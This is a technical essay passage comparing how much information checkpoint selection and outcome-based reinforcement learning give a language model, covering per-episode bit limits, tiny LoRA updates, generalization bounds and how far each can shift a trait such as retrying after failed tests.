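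METR's published estimates have wide margins of uncertainty. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Much of that width comes from not knowing how the model would do on a different set of tasks, and METR warns that its intervals overstate the variation between runs. Still, these models come from different generations, and two checkpoints a few days apart in the same training run would be far harder to tell apart.

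Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, since halving it from 9 points would take four times as many long tasks, or 124 instead of 31. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. By January the suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and a task that every candidate passes doesn't help rank them.

METR has since revised the suite and published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so the January task counts no longer describe its latest measurements. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Harder tasks can also fail to separate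 candidates. One of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. If a developer had scored 27 checkpoints by the number of useful designs and got the same result, all 27 would have tied at zero.

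## How much information outcome rewards supply

A developer who picks one of 27 checkpoints gets at most 4.75 bits of information from the tests, however many episodes they include. In outcome RL, every episode ends in a reward that can change the weights, so the upper limit grows with the number of episodes. For three training runs with published episode counts, the limit is between about 200,000 and 5.3 million bits. It is lower if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and it falls as tasks get longer, because the same amount of compute then allows fewer episodes.

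### The update from one episode

Most RL for language models uses some form of the policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token. For one episode, the policy gradient is

g = A × ∇ log π(τ)

The episode, τ, is everything the model wrote during the attempt. π(τ) is the probability that the model would write exactly that text with its current weights, and its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens. The gradient, ∇, has one number for each weight, and together these numbers give the direction to move the weights to make the episode more probable. The output of tools, such as an error message, affects what the model writes next, but the probability of that output doesn't depend on the weights, so it adds nothing to the gradient.

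A is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the reward the model would have earned anyway. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a task pass, and the baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other 15. The baseline is 0.2 for a passing attempt, so its advantage is 0.8. For a failing attempt, the baseline is about 0.27 and the advantage is about −0.27. The training program multiplies each episode's gradient by its advantage, averages the results and moves the weights a short way in that direction.

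The logarithm lets the developer estimate the gradient from a sample of episodes. The developer wants to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(τ) × reward over every episode the model could produce, and there are too many episodes to list. Because ∇π(τ) equals π(τ) × ∇ log π(τ), the gradient of that sum is the average of reward × ∇ log π(τ) over the episodes the model produces. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the episode from the reward leaves this average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Several related methods differ from it in their details, but *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) points out that they all share the same core, an advantage times the gradient of a log-probability.

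Even with a single reward for the whole episode, training can reinforce the right step on average. Suppose a test fails halfway through a task, and the model then gives up half the time and continues half the time. If it continues, it passes 40% of the time, so its overall pass rate from that point is 20%, which serves as the baseline. An episode in which the model continued has an advantage of 0.8 if it passed and −0.2 if it failed. The average advantage of continuing is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, whereas giving up always gets −0.2. Training makes the model more likely to continue, even though most of the episodes in which it continued failed.

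*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that when the only reward is final success and actions have deterministic results, the advantage of a step equals the change it makes in the chance of success. It also shows that GRPO can recover this credit by comparing the episodes in a group, without a second model to judge individual steps.

Some set-ups also give longer episodes more weight in training. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) trains models to operate apps through their screens. Its default objective applies the episode's advantage to every response and averages over all responses in a batch, so an episode with 40 responses has four times the weight of one with 10. An alternative weighting removes this difference. Under the default, the longer episode has more influence on the model's parameters, but its reward supplies no more information,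 because both episodes end in a single pass or fail.

### At most one bit per episode

For a pass rate of p, the entropy of a pass-or-fail reward is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This ceiling peaks at 1 bit when the pass rate p is 50%. At low pass rates, methods like GRPO also get no training signal from the many groups in which every attempt fails.

| Pass rate | Most bits per episode | Chance that 8 attempts give mixed results |
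|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

A pass rate of 75% has the same entropy as one of 25%, and 99% has the same entropy as 1%, since a rare failure is as surprising as a rare success. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that two other measures of the training signal, the number of success–failure pairs in a group of attempts and the average squared advantage, also peak when half the attempts pass.

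They then used this to speed up RL on software repair. Their program replayed the opening of a successful attempt when most attempts at a task failed, or of a failed attempt when most passed, and let the model continue from there. A model with 14 billion weights needed 170 training steps to reach the score that ordinary RL reached in 300.

Low pass rates hurt RL much more than they hurt supervised training. In supervised training, a model that gave the right answer a probability of p gets −log2(p) bits from seeing it. For an answer with a probability of one in 100,000, that is almost 17 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies about 0.0002 bits per attempt. The maximum information per attempt is higher for RL only when the pass rate is above 50%. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, then most of the computing needed to get from one in 100,000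 to one in two is used while rewards supply almost no information. This is a strong reason to start RL from a model that already succeeds sometimes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts this reasoning and says that one purpose of midtraining is to bring the model to a reasonable pass rate before RL begins.

The proof that the update itself can't exceed this limit comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues. It treats the reward rule, meaning whatever determines which episodes pass, as the unknown that training has to discover:

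information in the update about the reward rule

≤ information in the episode and its advantage together

= information that the advantage adds once the episode is known

≤ entropy of the advantage

The first step follows from the data processing inequality, because the training program calculates the update from the episode and its advantage. The second assumes that the episode's text alone reveals nothing about the reward rule. The third holds because the advantage can't provide more information than its entropy. With a fixed baseline and a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage has only two possible values, so its entropy is H(p). The argument doesn't depend on the size of the model.

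### Totals for real training runs

Thinking Machines Lab used this limit to argue that RL needs very few trainable weights. In one of its experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million episodes, so the rewards could supply at most 5.3 million bits.

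Training on software tasks can involve fewer episodes. Zhu and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary RL run on a model with 32 billion weights, reached its best score after 410 steps, each with 64 tasks and 8 attempts per task. The run used about 210,000 episodes and took 268 hours on 32 Nvidia B200 chips. On average, only about 31 of the 64 groups in a step had mixed results, and the program dropped the rest. The remaining groups contained about 101,000 episodes, each supplying at most one bit. Knowing which groups remained adds at most one bit per group, or 26,000 bits in total. The run's outcome rewards therefore supplied at most about 127,000 bits, rather than 210,000.

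These totals are small for the amount of text involved. Toby Ord estimated the ratio of information to text in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The largest companies don't usually publish the length of their training episodes, so he used indirect evidence. DeepSeek-R1, a later model than R1-Zero, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum episode length for training on long reasoning, so he estimated that this training supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.

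Ord estimates that outcome rewards supply less than 1 bit of information per million tokens on long agentic tasks. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million input and output tokens per task, and o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guessed that about a million of those tokens were output. Models have since succeeded at much longer tasks, so episodes at the limit of their abilities may now be longer.

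Pretraining, by comparison, supplies information with every token. Ord puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token at the start, when the model cannot yet predict the next token, and about 3 bits for most of the run. Pretraining can therefore supply at least a million times as much information per token as RL on long tasks. Ord cautions that a model may learn much less than these maximums, and that much of the information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

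### The effect of longer tasks

A simple illustration shows how task length affects the ceiling. Assume that R1-Zero's episodes averaged 10,000 tokens, so that the whole run produced about 53 billion tokens, and hold that total fixed. The most information the rewards could supply is then

bits ≤ total tokens / tokens per episode

With episodes of a million tokens, the same budget covers 53,000 episodes, which supply at most 53,000 bits. With episodes of 100 million tokens, it covers 530 episodes and the ceiling is 530 bits. The ceiling falls to 24 bits, about the limit for five rounds of choosing among 27 candidates, only when an episode takes about 2 billion tokens. These figures are hypothetical because they hold the budget fixed, and developers can increase it as tasks get longer. With a hundred times as many tokens, the ceiling for million-token episodes would return to 5.3 million bits.

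The 24 bits from selection and the 24 bits from RL can be compared because both are limits on the information in feedback. But selection would need far more testing to reach its limit. Five rounds of 27 candidates need at least 135 episodes, one for each candidate, and at 2 billion tokens each, those episodes would take more than five times the budget of the whole RL run. In general, testing N candidates once each takes N episodes and supplies at most log2(N) bits, while N episodes of RL can supply up to N bits. Longer tasks reduce both limits, and selection has the higher limit only if the developer selects on shorter tests than those used in training.

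Even the smaller totals could be enough information for a model to learn a general lesson. Whether it is worth continuing after a failed test is close to a yes-or-no question, and 530 bits could in principle encode the answers to many such questions, but not the right fix for each of thousands of different bugs.

### Attempts that share an answer

One bit per episode is sometimes an overestimate, because attempts at the same question aren't independent. Suppose a mathematics problem has exactly one right answer, and 16 attempts at it produce five different answers. The rewards can show one of six things: which of the five is right, or that none is. The group therefore supplies at most log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, rather than 16.

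If all 16 answers differ, the limit is log2(17), or about 4.1 bits. Applying this limit to every group in R1-Zero's training lowers the total from 5.3 million bits to about 1.4 million. For the 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, the total falls from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. These lower figures assume that every question has a single right answer. Software tasks usually have many acceptable solutions, and 16 different programs can pass or fail in almost any combination, so the reduction doesn't apply to them.

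Comparison within a group can also make one episode's advantage look more informative than its reward. A passing attempt has a large advantage if the others failed and a small one if most of them passed, so the advantage can take more than two values and have more than 1 bit of entropy. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, relays Yingru Li's argument that a single advantage supplies at most log2(B) bits, where B is the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, B is the number of distinct values the advantage is divided into. Whichever formula is used, a group of 16 pass-or-fail attempts can't supply more than 16 bits, because all its advantages are calculated from the same 16 rewards.

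### Richer feedback

A developer can raise the limit by grading more finely. If the reward is the number of tests passed out of ten, it has 11 possible values and can supply up to 3.5 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory supply 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Process rewards, which grade the individual steps of an episode, can supply much more information than outcome rewards. Grading each of fifty steps pass or fail supplies at most 50 bits. According to Lu, Li's argument allows for this, since an update with a separate advantage for each step can carry as much information as the entropy of all the rewards in the episode. But if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, its entropy is at most 1 bit, however many step-by-step advantages a program derives from it.

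Distillation trains a model on a signal for every token. In on-policy distillation, the model makes its own attempt, and a teacher's probabilities show how the teacher would have continued at each point. *SRPO* (2026) argues that this supplies information in proportion to the episode's length, and that distillation can match RL with 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. In the paper's own method, though, the teacher is the same model after it has reflected on its attempt, so the teacher's signal can't contain more information about the outside world than the model had when it reflected.

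Written feedback does add new information. An error message may identify which line of a program failed and why, whereas a reward of zero shows only that the program didn't pass. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a model attempt a task, read a critique and try again, then trains it to do as well on the first attempt as it did on the second. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses runtime errors and judges' comments in a similar way.

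Their method also outperformed ordinary RL where the environment returned only a score. In those cases they used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones. That added no outside information, so the improvement must have come from making better use of the same rewards rather than from a higher bit rate.

### What the environment adds

The one-bit proof has a weak point when the model uses tools. It assumes that the text of an episode reveals nothing about the reward rule, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem that the model solves without help. A coding model runs tests and reads error messages during the episode, and their contents depend on the same program that the final tests will check. The proof's second step then fails, and the limit needs another term:

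information in the update ≤ information in the episode about the reward rule + entropy of the advantage

The first term can be far larger than one bit if the model receives a lot of test output and its later text depends on that output.

A model can also learn facts unrelated to grading from an update. Suppose a model lists the contents of a folder, finds a file with an unusual name, opens it and then passes. The update makes every token the model wrote more probable, including the file name. After enough such episodes, the model may write the name without looking it up. The name came from the environment, and the reward only determined whether the update made it more or less probable.

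Thinking Machines Lab says that the limit of one bit per episode isn't a fundamental property of RL and may apply only to policy gradients. A model trained to predict its observations, for example, could learn more from each episode. For outcome RL on long tasks, the safest reading is that the final reward supplies at most one bit about what gets rewarded, while the update as a whole may carry more information.

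### Few bits and large effects

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, even though rewards supply so little information. It suggests that the few bits RL gets are more relevant to the task. Supervised training adjusts a model to predict every token, including the many that have little to do with whether the task succeeds, while the reward depends only on success. As evidence, the essay points out that RL tends to beat supervised training on a model's own successful attempts, although the supervised version has a signal at every token.

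The essay is explicitly speculative and assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. The reward targets persistence less directly. In the earlier example, 60% of the episodes where the model carried on after a failed test still failed, so many of the rewards discouraged carrying on, although they favoured it on average.

Rewards can greatly improve a model's accuracy without supplying any information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's answers to arithmetic problems by coin toss, and they prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness. The starting checkpoint of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) got 13.5% of the problems right. Eight training runs from that checkpoint gained 26.8 percentage points on average, and four of them ended between 59% and 77.5%.

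The result is erratic. Across twelve checkpoints from midtraining, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after midtraining began, on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The effect of identical feedback depended on the starting model, so counting the bits in the feedback couldn't have predicted either gain.

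The prompts also contributed. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it apparently brought out behaviour that the model already had and that random updates could sometimes strengthen. A developer who kept the most accurate run would also add as many as 5 bits of selection, this time with information about the right answers.

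RL is limited when a task does require specific new information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted secret numbers in the answers to some training examples. They trained the same small set of added weights either by supervised fine-tuning on the answers or by GRPO, which rewarded the model's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none of either.

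An eight-digit number takes about 27 bits to specify, and a model guessing at random would need 100 million attempts, on average, to get it right and earn its first reward. The difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was much smaller on ordinary three-digit addition. When both methods had reached the same accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. However, the answers were only a few digits long, so this ratio is weak evidence about episodes with thousands of tokens.

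If a model already carries on after a setback in some of its attempts, rewards can start to strengthen that behavior from the first batch. The model doesn't have to find it by guessing, as it would with a secret number.

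## How large a change reinforcement learning needs to make

Strengthening something a model already does may take only a small change to its weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used outcome RL to raise a model's score on mathematics problems from 76% to 91% while training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The rewards in their run could supply up to 90,000 bits of information, so the update can hold only a tiny fraction of that amount.

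### Adapters with very few trained numbers

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1, it adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. But a model has hundreds of such matrices, so even the smallest LoRA adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 contains about 3 million trained numbers.

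TinyLoRA, a method from Morris and colleagues, can train as few as one number for the whole model. It uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix into simple components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. TinyLoRA freezes the two strongest components of each matrix and adjusts only a 2 × 2 table that sets how the two input patterns feed the two output patterns. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains that table directly, which requires at least one number for every matrix in the model.

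TinyLoRA instead builds the table by adding up fixed random tables, and it trains only how much of each one to add. It can then use the same amounts in many matrices, or in all of them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the frozen components, each P is a random table, and the v's are the trained numbers. With a single v for the whole model, setting v to zero leaves the model unchanged, and changing v moves every adapted matrix along its own fixed direction. This alters billions of weights, but the change takes only 16 bits to describe to someone who already has the original model, the random tables and the program.

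### What 13 numbers achieved

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, and the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, for 90,000 episodes in total. The model reached 95% with 120 trained numbers instead of 13, and gained about 4 points with a single number. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

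The update may contain even fewer than 208 bits of information. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters could store only 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, although a computer typically uses 16 bits for each. At that rate, 13 numbers would hold between 26 and 44 bits. This estimate is rough because the adapters in that experiment had far more than 13 numbers.

In a second set of experiments, which used harder training problems and a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and adjusting 13 numbers raised the score only to 91.8%. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore have come from adapting to the format of the prompt or the answer. The second set still showed a clear improvement on harder tests. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted 13 numbers and to 55.2% when it adjusted all 7.6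 billion weights, so adjusting 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) applied TinyLoRA to ten models. They report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by only 2.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even with an ordinary LoRA adapter. Morris and colleagues had reported a 10-point gain for the same model on that benchmark with 13 numbers. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since Kulkarni and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per answer during training and Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072. Differences in testing may also have contributed, because the 10-point gain compares a trained model with a baseline score from an earlier paper.

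Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and reported the best result. Choosing the best of seven adds at most 2.8 bits of selection and may slightly inflate the scores. They point out that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models responded less, barely improving with fewer than five trained parameters and needing about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show how small an update could be for software work or other long tasks.

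Larger models seem to need smaller updates. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights got only about 29% of its full gain from training 16 numbers, while the model with 7 billion weights got two-thirds of its gain from training 13. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion weights might need only a handful of numbers for many tasks, but they didn't test any model close to that size.

Their tentative explanation is that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Carrying on after a failed test might also only require the model to do more often something it can already do. However, none of these experiments measured persistence.

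### Guarantees from a compressed update

A small update can also support a mathematical guarantee about performance on new problems. C bits can encode only 2^C different updates. If an update that small does well on far more than C training problems, it can't have memorized the answers, and its score is unlikely to be due to luck.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this reasoning into a bound for outcome RL:

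true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts at each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A bound is vacuous if its guarantee is useless, such as an accuracy of at least minus 20%, and this bound is usually vacuous for ordinary adapters. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary from the investment company that sponsored the work, explains that with 500,000 problems and a penalty of 10 points, the update must fit in a few kilobytes. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for a 4-billion-weight model is more than 500 times too large.

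The final updates were smaller than that budget, between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or less than one kilobyte each. The mathematics update took 7,726 bits, with 456,285 training problems. With 64 attempts per problem and a 5% chance of failure, the penalty is about 9 points, plus 2 more because the team measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems.

In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the measured accuracy of the untrained model. On database queries, the untrained model scored about 4% and the guaranteed accuracy was about 56%. Part of that improvement may be due to format, since training penalized answers that the checking program couldn't read. The guarantees cover only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

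These figures measure the size of the final update, not how much rewards taught it directly. The team first trained a teacher by RL with a much larger adapter. A student with 3,984 trained numbers then made its own attempts at the problems and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Finally, the team rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The bound counts only the bits in the finished student, regardless of the teacher's size or how much information the training used.

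When the team trained the small adapter directly on rewards, without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by about 15 points on average. A change that fits into a kilobyte can therefore be hard to find by training only an adapter of that size.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result with larger adapters. It covers four pairs of models, each a base model and its RL-trained version. In each pair, an adapter with less than half a percent as many weights as the base model learned from the RL-trained model on 100 problems and matched its accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. The paper concludes that the adapter captured the entire change in the model's distribution of text, but equal accuracy doesn't show that, since two models can get the same score and behave differently elsewhere.

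### Few bits, aimed at the task

Rewards provide few bits of information, but those bits concern the task, which may explain why such small updates are enough. Morris and colleagues also argue that RL filters out irrelevant detail. Supervised training teaches the wording of a solution along with everything else, but in RL the wording varies between attempts. Wording that doesn't affect success appears about equally often in good and bad attempts, so its influence on the weights cancels out over many episodes, while the influence of anything that raises the pass rate accumulates.

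If this is right, RL should have the greatest advantage when the adapter has no room for irrelevant detail. The scores with 13 numbers, 91% for RL and 83% for supervised learning, fit that prediction. But the comparison changed the training data as well as the method, since the supervised version learned from solutions written by someone else, while RL used the model's own attempts. A fairer test would train the same 13 numbers by supervised learning on the model's own correct solutions, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might behave differently.

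The distillation results count against a strong form of the explanation, in which a signal on every token obscures the useful part. Zhu, Alur and Kang's student models received such a signal and did better than small adapters trained on rewards alone. But the teacher had already learned from rewards what to change, so its signal probably pointed towards success too. A signal seems to work when it points towards success, and a signal on every token can do that if it comes from a good teacher.

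The bits don't always need to be aimed either, since Mao and colleagues got large gains from some checkpoints with rewards assigned by coin toss. The explanation is most convincing when a task needs a specific change that random updates are unlikely to make. It also implies that a few hundred well-aimed bits can bring out an existing skill but can't teach a model a language from scratch.

### Trying settings and following a gradient

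If the whole update is one 16-bit number, it has at most 65,536 possible values. A developer could make a candidate from each value, test them all and keep the best, which would be checkpoint selection with a limit of 16 bits. This quickly becomes impossible as the update includes more numbers.

| Trained numbers | Bits | Possible settings | Settings if each number has only five values |
|---|---|---|---|
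| 1 | 16 | 65,536 | 5 |
| 2 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 25 |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 625 |
| 8 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 390,625 |
| 13 | 208 | 4.1 × 10⁶² | 1.2 billion |

A search would not need to try all 65,536 values of each number, because neighbouring values have almost the same effect. The last column assumes that five values per number are enough, as they were for Zhu, Alur and Kang's students. Even then, 13 numbers allow 1.2 billion combinations, and testing each one once would take more than 13,000 times as many episodes as Morris and colleagues' training run.

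RL avoids this because it doesn't have to try every combination. From one batch of attempts, the policy gradient estimates which way to move all 13 numbers at once, so a fourteenth would add almost no work instead of multiplying it. Each update then starts from the improved settings. The estimate is noisy, and the process can miss the best combination.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested how much a search can improve a model without using a gradient. Their method, Bayesian optimization, scores one setting of the trained numbers on 256 training problems, fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting. A typical run tested about 400 settings and generated roughly as many answers as the RL run it was compared with. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the search raised the MATH-500 score by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points with one, two and four trained numbers.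 RL raised it by 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 points with the same adapters.

The search lost its lead on that benchmark at eight numbers, and with 256 it was almost 5 points behind RL on average across two Qwen models. This roughly matches the table, since 400 tests can cover much of a coarse grid with four dials but only a tiny part of one with eight. On base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, neither method gained much with four numbers or fewer, apparently because the random directions in those adapters contained few improvements.

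Bayesian optimization goes beyond checkpoint selection because it uses earlier scores to decide which candidates to create next. If the developers had fixed 400 settings in advance and picked the best, the choice would have supplied at most 8.6 bits.

Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's weights, score many noisy copies, shift the weights towards the noise that scored well, and repeat. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), this works directly on all of a model's billions of weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites results comparable to GRPO's on reasoning tasks, but also evidence that small models forget more of their other skills. Evolution strategies are a form of training because every round changes the weights, and they show that training can succeed with scores alone if each round builds on the last.

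A single round of selection can also do well when the candidates vary enough. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 copies of a model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and tested each copy on 200 problems. They kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each question by vote. This mostly matched or beat GRPO for the same amount of training compute, although the GRPO model usually gave only one answer per question and also improved when several of its answers were combined by vote.

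Choosing 50 of 5,000 copies can supply about 400 bits, compared with 12.3 for choosing one. Keeping only the best copy worked much less well than the vote but still improved substantially on the original model.

The result depends on how many good models lie near the starting weights. On GSM8K, 64% of the noisy copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights did at least as well as the original, compared with none for a model with half a billion weights. Gan and Isola suggest that the abundance of improvements near large models may partly explain why random rewards sometimes help.

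Many of the improvements were shallow. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points from putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 from solving problems it had got wrong before. Copies that improved at one task tended to get worse at others.

Selection can therefore produce a small change only if the candidates already vary in the right direction. Kulkarni and colleagues created that variation by turning the dials, and Gan and Isola created it with noise. Checkpoints from an ordinary training run differ only in the ways that training happened to change them.

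Suppose a single setting controlled how often a model continues after a failed test. If 27 candidates had settings spread evenly across the range, an accurate benchmark could identify one close to the best setting with less than 5 bits of selection. If all 27 had nearly the same setting, selection couldn't change it much, but RL still could, as long as the model continued in some attempts and gave up in others.

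## How far each process can move a trait

Suppose a model retries after half of its failures. How much checkpoint selection or RL would raise that rate depends on how much retrying varies among the candidate checkpoints or episodes, and on how strongly it correlates with the score.

### From score to trait

Suppose the scores in a pool of items, either candidates or episodes, follow a bell curve, and let s be an item's score in standard deviations above the average. The simplest way to favour high scores is to multiply each item's probability by e^(βs) and rescale so the probabilities add up to one. This shifts the bell curve up by β standard deviations without changing its width.

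The logarithm of an item's new probability divided by its old one is βs − β²/2. Since s now averages β, that logarithm averages β²/2, which is the KL divergence in nats. A reweighting that costs K nats therefore gives

score shift = √(2K) standard deviations of the score

If the trait and the score are jointly normal with correlation r, an item one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, r standard deviations above average in the trait. So

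trait shift = r × √(2K) × standard deviation of the trait

No other way of reweighting by score gives a larger gain in average score for the same K. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the score. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

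Mroueh proved the same ceiling for any score whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and noted that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. With somewhat heavier tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K. The extra term could matter if one candidate comes from an unusually good training recipe.

For the best of 27 candidates, K is ln(27) − 26/27, or 2.33 nats, so the ceiling is 2.16 standard deviations. The actual lead is about 2.0. The lead is below the ceiling because the winners' scores vary only about half as much as the pool's, and narrowing the distribution adds KL divergence without raising the average.

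### Candidates and episodes

How far each process can move a trait depends above all on how much the trait varies, between candidate checkpoints for selection and between episodes of one model for outcome RL.

As an example, let the trait be the chance of retrying after a failure, and assume that

- the candidates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points
- the correlation r between retrying and success is 0.3, both across candidates and across episodes
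- half the variance in the candidates' benchmark scores is noise
- each episode contains one failure, and half of all episodes pass.

The noise reduces the correlation between the trait and the measured score from 0.3 to 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21. Choosing the best of 27 then raises the retry rate by 2.0 × 0.21 × 2 points, or about 0.8 points.

The spread between episodes of a single model is far larger than the spread between checkpoints. In each episode the model either retries or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance has a standard deviation of 50 points. This would be true even if all 27 checkpoints were identical. If RL reweights the episodes by reward and shifts their distribution by 0.1 nats, the formula gives a change of 0.3 × √0.2 × 50, or 6.7 points.

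Passing and retrying are yes-or-no outcomes and don't follow bell curves, so this figure is worth checking directly. A correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of episodes with a retry pass, compared with 35% of those without one. Some work passes without a retry because the failure didn't affect anything the final tests check. A shift of 0.1 nats raises the share of passing episodes from 50% to 72%. Since 65% of passing episodes and 35% of failing ones contain a retry, the new retry rate is 0.72 × 65% + 0.28 × 35%, or 56.6%. The exact gain is therefore 6.6 points, about eight times the gain from selection.

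For selection to match that, the candidates' retry rates would need a standard deviation of about 16 points, so that roughly a third of them retried less than 34% or more than 66% of the time. Conversely, RL could match the 0.8 points from selection with a reweighting of only about 0.0016 nats.

### What the result depends on

The 2-point spread and the correlation of 0.3 are assumptions. Among the 30 late checkpoints of a small model that Heineman and colleagues examined, science scores had about a fifth of that spread, but retrying could vary more than science scores do. A developer could measure the spread in retrying by giving every checkpoint the same tasks with planted failures. With 2,500 failures per checkpoint, the sampling error would be one point, small enough to detect a 2-point spread.

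The table shows how many points each process adds to the retry rate under other assumptions.

| Correlation r | Best of 27, spread of 2 points | Best of 27, spread of 5 points | Best of 27, spread of 16 points | One RL reweighting of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

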